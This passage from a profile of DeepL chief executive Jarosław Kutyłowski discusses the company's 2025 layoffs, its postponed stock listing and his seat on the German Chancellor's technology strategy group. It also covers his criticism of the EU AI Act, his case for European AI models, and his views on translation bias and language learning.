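A less flattering explanation is that general AI models were hurting DeepL's business. A company that already pays for ChatGPT or Claude has a good translator included and may see no reason to pay for another. Kutyłowski's own explanation is also incomplete, because if AI lets every employee do more, a company with plenty of demand can keep them all and build more products. Cutting a quarter of its staff makes more sense if the company needs to save money or doesn't expect sales to keep up with what they could produce.

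But DeepL was also expanding in some areas. The Decoder's *AI translation company DeepL cuts around 250 jobs* reported the Mixhalo deal and the San Francisco office alongside the layoffs, and a company in serious trouble would probably have postponed both. Both explanations could be true, since pressure from general models would be a good reason to reorganise around AI early. Reliable financial accounts for 2025 would help show how much of the decision was about money.

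DeepL's current headcount is also unclear. Cutting 250 jobs from just over 1,000 should leave just over 750, yet DeepL still reported "more than 900 employees" in its announcement of 17 June. Some of those who lost their jobs may have been working out their notice, or DeepL may not have updated the standard text at the end of its press releases.

### Autumn 2026 and the case for staying private

LKZ's *Übersetzen mit eigenem Tonfall* (2026), an agency report from 15 September, describes DeepL as concentrating even more on business customers and speech after painful staff cuts. On 11 November DeepL presented Aure, which it called its most lifelike voice model so far. Fifteen days later it released Aure v2, which it described as its fastest model for speech translation. DeepL also told its customers that voice translation was one of its reasons for starting to use Amazon's data centres.

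A year earlier, DeepL had seemed to be heading for the stock market. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that the company had held early talks with financial advisers about a listing in the United States, possibly in 2026. It was reportedly seeking a valuation of up to $5 billion, two and a half times its 2024 valuation. DeepL also changed finance chiefs. osna.fm's *DeepL IPO* relays a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt, citing sources who said that Markus Harder left partly because he lacked experience in preparing a listing. His successor, Martino Cadoni, joined in November 2025 from Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had gone public in New York two months before. DeepL emphasized his experience with listings when it introduced him.

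The listing had not happened by the following September, when Kutyłowski argued in Tech.eu's *DeepL boss* (2026) that being private had a "lot of advantages" at the moment. This is plausible for a company in the middle of a reorganisation, because private companies don't have to explain quarterly results to the stock market or risk an overnight fall in their share price after a bad quarter. A listing would also require DeepL to publish detailed accounts, and investors would look closely at how general models were affecting its growth.

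Staying private also makes it harder for investors and employees to sell their shares. Benchmark has held its stake since around the end of 2018, and venture capital funds eventually have to return money to their own investors. By saying "right now", Kutyłowski left open a later listing, and hiring Cadoni would still make sense if he has only postponed it.

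## How is he regarded, and what does he argue about AI in Europe?

Kutyłowski is well regarded in the German-speaking press, mostly because DeepL competed with Google and survived. In May 2024 the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung called him a "grounded visionary", and Porta Polonica used the phrase for the title of its profile. He told the newspaper that DeepL had probably made a few right decisions about developing the product. The article wasn't all praise, since its headline mentioned the company's "crisis" as well as its rise.

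Porta Polonica's profile is warmer and less careful. It dates DeepL's launch to 2016, a year too early, and says DeepL translated with "near total accuracy" while other programs produced a "mishmash of jumbled words". The early outside tests found no gap anywhere near that large.

Porta Polonica calls Kutyłowski "an elusive figure", and the presenter of *Jaroslaw Kutylowski (DeepL) im Interview über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2025), a February television interview, said it had taken months to get an appointment with him. That May he spoke at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, where the researcher Katharina Meyer asked how it felt to be Europe's AI poster child. According to the transcript of *re:publica 25* (2025), he replied that it only added to the pressure, but he was proud when other founders told him DeepL had been brave to take on the big American companies.

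Most of the honours associated with Kutyłowski belong to DeepL, including the Forbes AI 50, a list of promising private AI companies, and the Webby Awards for websites and online services. He appeared on NYSE's video channel to talk about Fast Company's list of the most innovative companies, which included DeepL. The clearest recognition of Kutyłowski himself is his seat on the German Chancellor's strategy group for technology and innovation.

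### The Chancellor's strategy group

The group first met on 6 November 2025, and DeepL (2025) announced Kutyłowski's appointment the next day. Its permanent government members are Chancellor Friedrich Merz, the head of his office, and the ministers for finance, economic affairs and research. Eight people from business and science sit on its steering committee, including Özlem Türeci, who co-founded the vaccine maker BioNTech. Kutyłowski is the only one of the eight who runs an AI software company.

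The best account of what the group does is Deutscher Bundestag's *Arbeitsweise, Zusammensetzung und Ziele des „Strategiekreises für Technologie und Innovation“* (2026), the government's reply to 33 questions from the Greens. The group follows new technology and recommends priorities and measures, but it can't decide anything itself. The Chancellery chooses the topics, and the ministries decide what to do with the recommendations. The government had called the group its highest advisory body on technology and innovation, but told the Greens that "highest" refers to the Chancellor's involvement.

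The government also said that it appoints members as individuals, partly for their independent judgement, which makes the seat a personal distinction. This approach is slightly at odds with DeepL's announcement, in which Kutyłowski said he would be "representing the AI industry perspective".

The first meeting covered AI and defence, including how to speed up military procurement. The second continued with both topics, as the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2026) reported in March. The government keeps the group's papers confidential, and the group has no duty to report to parliament. Kutyłowski has access to the Chancellor, but outsiders therefore can't tell what he has recommended or whether anyone has acted on it.

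### "Not to have an AI Act"

On the day of that first meeting, the German news service Table.Media published his bluntest comment on regulation as the title of a piece, *The easiest way would be not to have an AI Act* (2025). According to its summary, he believes in Europe as a place to develop AI but considers the Act a hindrance and wants Europe to be bolder. Calling this the easiest way may not amount to demanding repeal.

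The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The maker of a high-risk system must document how it works, check its training data, and monitor it after the sale. Most other uses have light requirements or none.

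Kutyłowski had been more diplomatic in March 2025, when Germany's incoming coalition reportedly wanted to soften the AI Act. In Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government’s bid to water down AI Act* (2025), he said only that the coalition's openness to "a tech and innovation agenda" encouraged him. Another founder, Daniel Khachab of the food-ordering company Choco, said in the same article that the Act "has to go".

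He explained his thinking more fully at re:publica. re:publica's *#rp25 Speaker Jarowslaw Kutylowski* (2025) had billed the talk as covering "regulation as an opportunity", but on stage he described regulation mainly as a burden. He said that European rules don't stop anyone from building a company, as DeepL shows, but that the more rules a company faces, the more it will turn to markets where progress is easier. He added that AI moves so fast that a company has to keep up constantly or fall behind. He was talking about regulation and bureaucracy in general, and didn't single out any part of the AI Act.

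This argument has some merit, especially for small companies. Sifted cites an estimate that complying with AI rules could cost a start-up €200,000 a year and take over 12 months. To pay for that, a company of ten people might have to do without two engineers. The estimate may be high, since it comes from the German AI Association and General Catalyst, which invests in start-ups. But moving abroad doesn't free a company from the Act, which applies to anyone who sells AI systems in the EU. To avoid it, a company has to give up its European customers or launch in Europe later than elsewhere, and late launches seem the more realistic danger.

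The strongest case against him comes from Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with companies and civil society groups. The companies generally supported the idea of regulating by risk but complained about overlapping laws, vague definitions, repetitive paperwork and late guidance. For example, the AI Act can require a medical device maker to prove again some of what it already has to prove under medical device law. The study recommends removing such duplication, postponing the high-risk duties and giving small companies more help, while keeping the Act's protections.

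Repealing the Act would get rid of the paperwork too, but companies would lose the single EU-wide law that some of those interviewed welcomed. Each of the 27 countries could then write its own law, and a company selling across Europe could end up with more work than before. The civil society groups also wanted to keep the Act's protections for people affected by AI, for instance against biometric surveillance.

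The study also records slower development, sceptical investors and companies avoiding high-risk products, which is roughly what Kutyłowski warned about. It includes too few interviews to show how common these complaints are. Still, it gives good reason to think the Act's worst problems can be fixed by narrower changes than repeal.

Some of his remarks are close to the Act's logic. At re:publica he contrasted translating an email, which the user checks before sending, with translating a contract and signing it unchecked. He said very different rules apply to such cases, and trust will matter more as AI becomes more powerful.

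He also has a commercial interest, because the Act covers DeepL. The burden on its translator is probably light, since ordinary translation isn't on the high-risk list and the extra duties for general-purpose models may not apply to models that, as he put it, can't do everything. DeepL Agent, which goes beyond translation, is more exposed. In *Why DeepL wouldn’t settle for “good enough” AI* (2025), he told the interviewer Seb Johnson that legal and human resources departments could use it. If a customer used it to sort job applications, the high-risk rules could apply.

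The EU has since moved towards his position, though well short of repeal. Thirteen days after the Table.Media article, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would change the AI Act and other digital laws. The proposal would delay the duties for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months, but it needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Germany's digital ministry has also pushed for a one-year delay and lighter duties for small companies, according to MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*.

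Chatbots must still identify themselves at first contact, and companies must still label photorealistic AI images they distribute, according to a summary from the University of Vienna. Many in the industry want the rules eased further. In October 2026, 59 leaders from European science, technology and business put "Simplification over Suffocation" first among five priorities in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter to the EU's heads of government.

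### Should Europe build its own models?

That month Kutyłowski also joined a dispute about whether Europe should keep trying to build the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen leans towards focusing on using AI. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic and that Europe's chance lies in applications that run on other companies' models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, calls giving up on frontier models "a fundamental mistake".

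Kutyłowski sided with Mensch. He told Politico that Europe needs "our own models" and "the whole value chain of AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He argued that companies now spend part of their software engineering budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the United States.

If a German company replaces €80,000 of engineering work with €20,000 of American AI, the €20,000 leaves Europe, whereas an engineer in Germany would have paid taxes and spent most of the salary there. Junestrand could reply that the company keeps the other €60,000. How the gains are divided depends on how much model makers can charge. If several compete, users keep most of the benefit, and Kutyłowski's observation about routers suggests that switching between models is getting easier. But switching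 offers little protection if every good model comes from the same one or two countries and their governments restrict access.

It is also unclear how far he agrees with Mensch. In the words Constantin quotes, Kutyłowski doesn't mention frontier models, and he has built his company on specialised ones. He may want Europe to build many kinds of model, which would be cheaper than trying to match the largest American labs.

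DeepL doesn't have the whole value chain either. It rents computing from Amazon, and Kutyłowski said at re:publica that Nvidia's chips were unavoidable. DeepL's models are also closed. Mensch warns that whoever owns a closed model decides its price and permitted uses, and Kutyłowski similarly said that keeping DeepL's models closed lets the company control what it offers and set limits, such as how many words people can translate per day. He also feared that larger rivals would use an open model to catch up. This makes business sense, but although DeepL is based in Cologne, its customers still depend on a supplier in much the way Mensch describes.

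He has said less about who should pay for European AI. At re:publica he called himself a fan of private financing, and said that if a company can't find investors, you learn something about the company. That is a demanding standard for a frontier lab, which needs far more money than DeepL has raised. When Meyer asked what he wanted from politicians, he said more public attention to the technology industry. He thought France had done this well and cheaply with Paris.

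His idea of sovereignty allows for expansion beyond Europe. He told Johnson that being in Europe had helped DeepL understand the language problem and win its first customers, but that technology companies have to aim at the whole world. DeepL expanded first into Asia, then into the United States.

### AI's effects, and learning languages

Kutyłowski is optimistic about AI. In March 2023 he told the German magazine Stern that people always find change hard, but that AI "will make our lives much better" if they use it the right way. In DeepL's November 2025 announcement, he said he expected AI to bring larger productivity gains than the internet or cloud computing. But he has doubts about the market, and told Johnson that month that a bubble was forming around DeepL.

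The dangers he describes are mostly practical. One is bias, which he and Bauer discuss in the recorded conversation *Deep Learning, Deep Impact*. The Turkish pronoun "o", for instance, can mean "he" or "she", and a system trained on texts in which most doctors are male may translate it as "he" whenever it refers to a doctor. Kutyłowski considers bias a particular problem for programs that write new text, and recommends careful data selection and technical safeguards. He doesn't want DeepL to censor what it translates. Asked on television about racist texts, he said that a translation should reproduce what the author wrote, because it only makes an existing text accessible.

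In the quick-fire round of the same interview, he said that AI would not replace humans, though it might already have surpassed them. Fifteen months later he gave AI as the reason for cutting a quarter of DeepL's jobs. In his short answer, he didn't address how many people can lose their jobs to AI even if plenty of work remains for people in general. In the television, re:publica and Slush interviews, he did not discuss alignment or severe risks such as people losing control of very capable AI systems.

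He has consistently said that people should keep learning languages. He said on television that he couldn't imagine a marriage conducted through a phone, and at re:publica that speaking Polish with old schoolmates connects him to the culture. He told Wilks (2026), in *Why learn German when AI can talk for you, asks DeepL CEO*, that some things can't be conveyed to people whose country hasn't been through the same history. He compared languages to arithmetic, which schools still teach even though computers do it better. He would like to learn Japanese next.

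The comparison is limited because children need arithmetic for almost all later mathematics, while many people learn a particular language to help them find work. Kutyłowski wants to remove that reason. He told Wilks that a French business should be able to start selling in Germany without thinking about German at all. If DeepL succeeds, people who would have learned German for their careers will need another reason, such as culture or friendship, and some of them probably won't learn it.

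He also argues that translation can protect small languages, because their speakers will have less need to switch to English. This is plausible if the translations are good, but small languages have the least text to train on. In 2023 he told Stern that DeepL would focus on the languages "that are really important in the world". DeepL's expansion to more than 100 languages in 2025 fits his argument better than that earlier focus.
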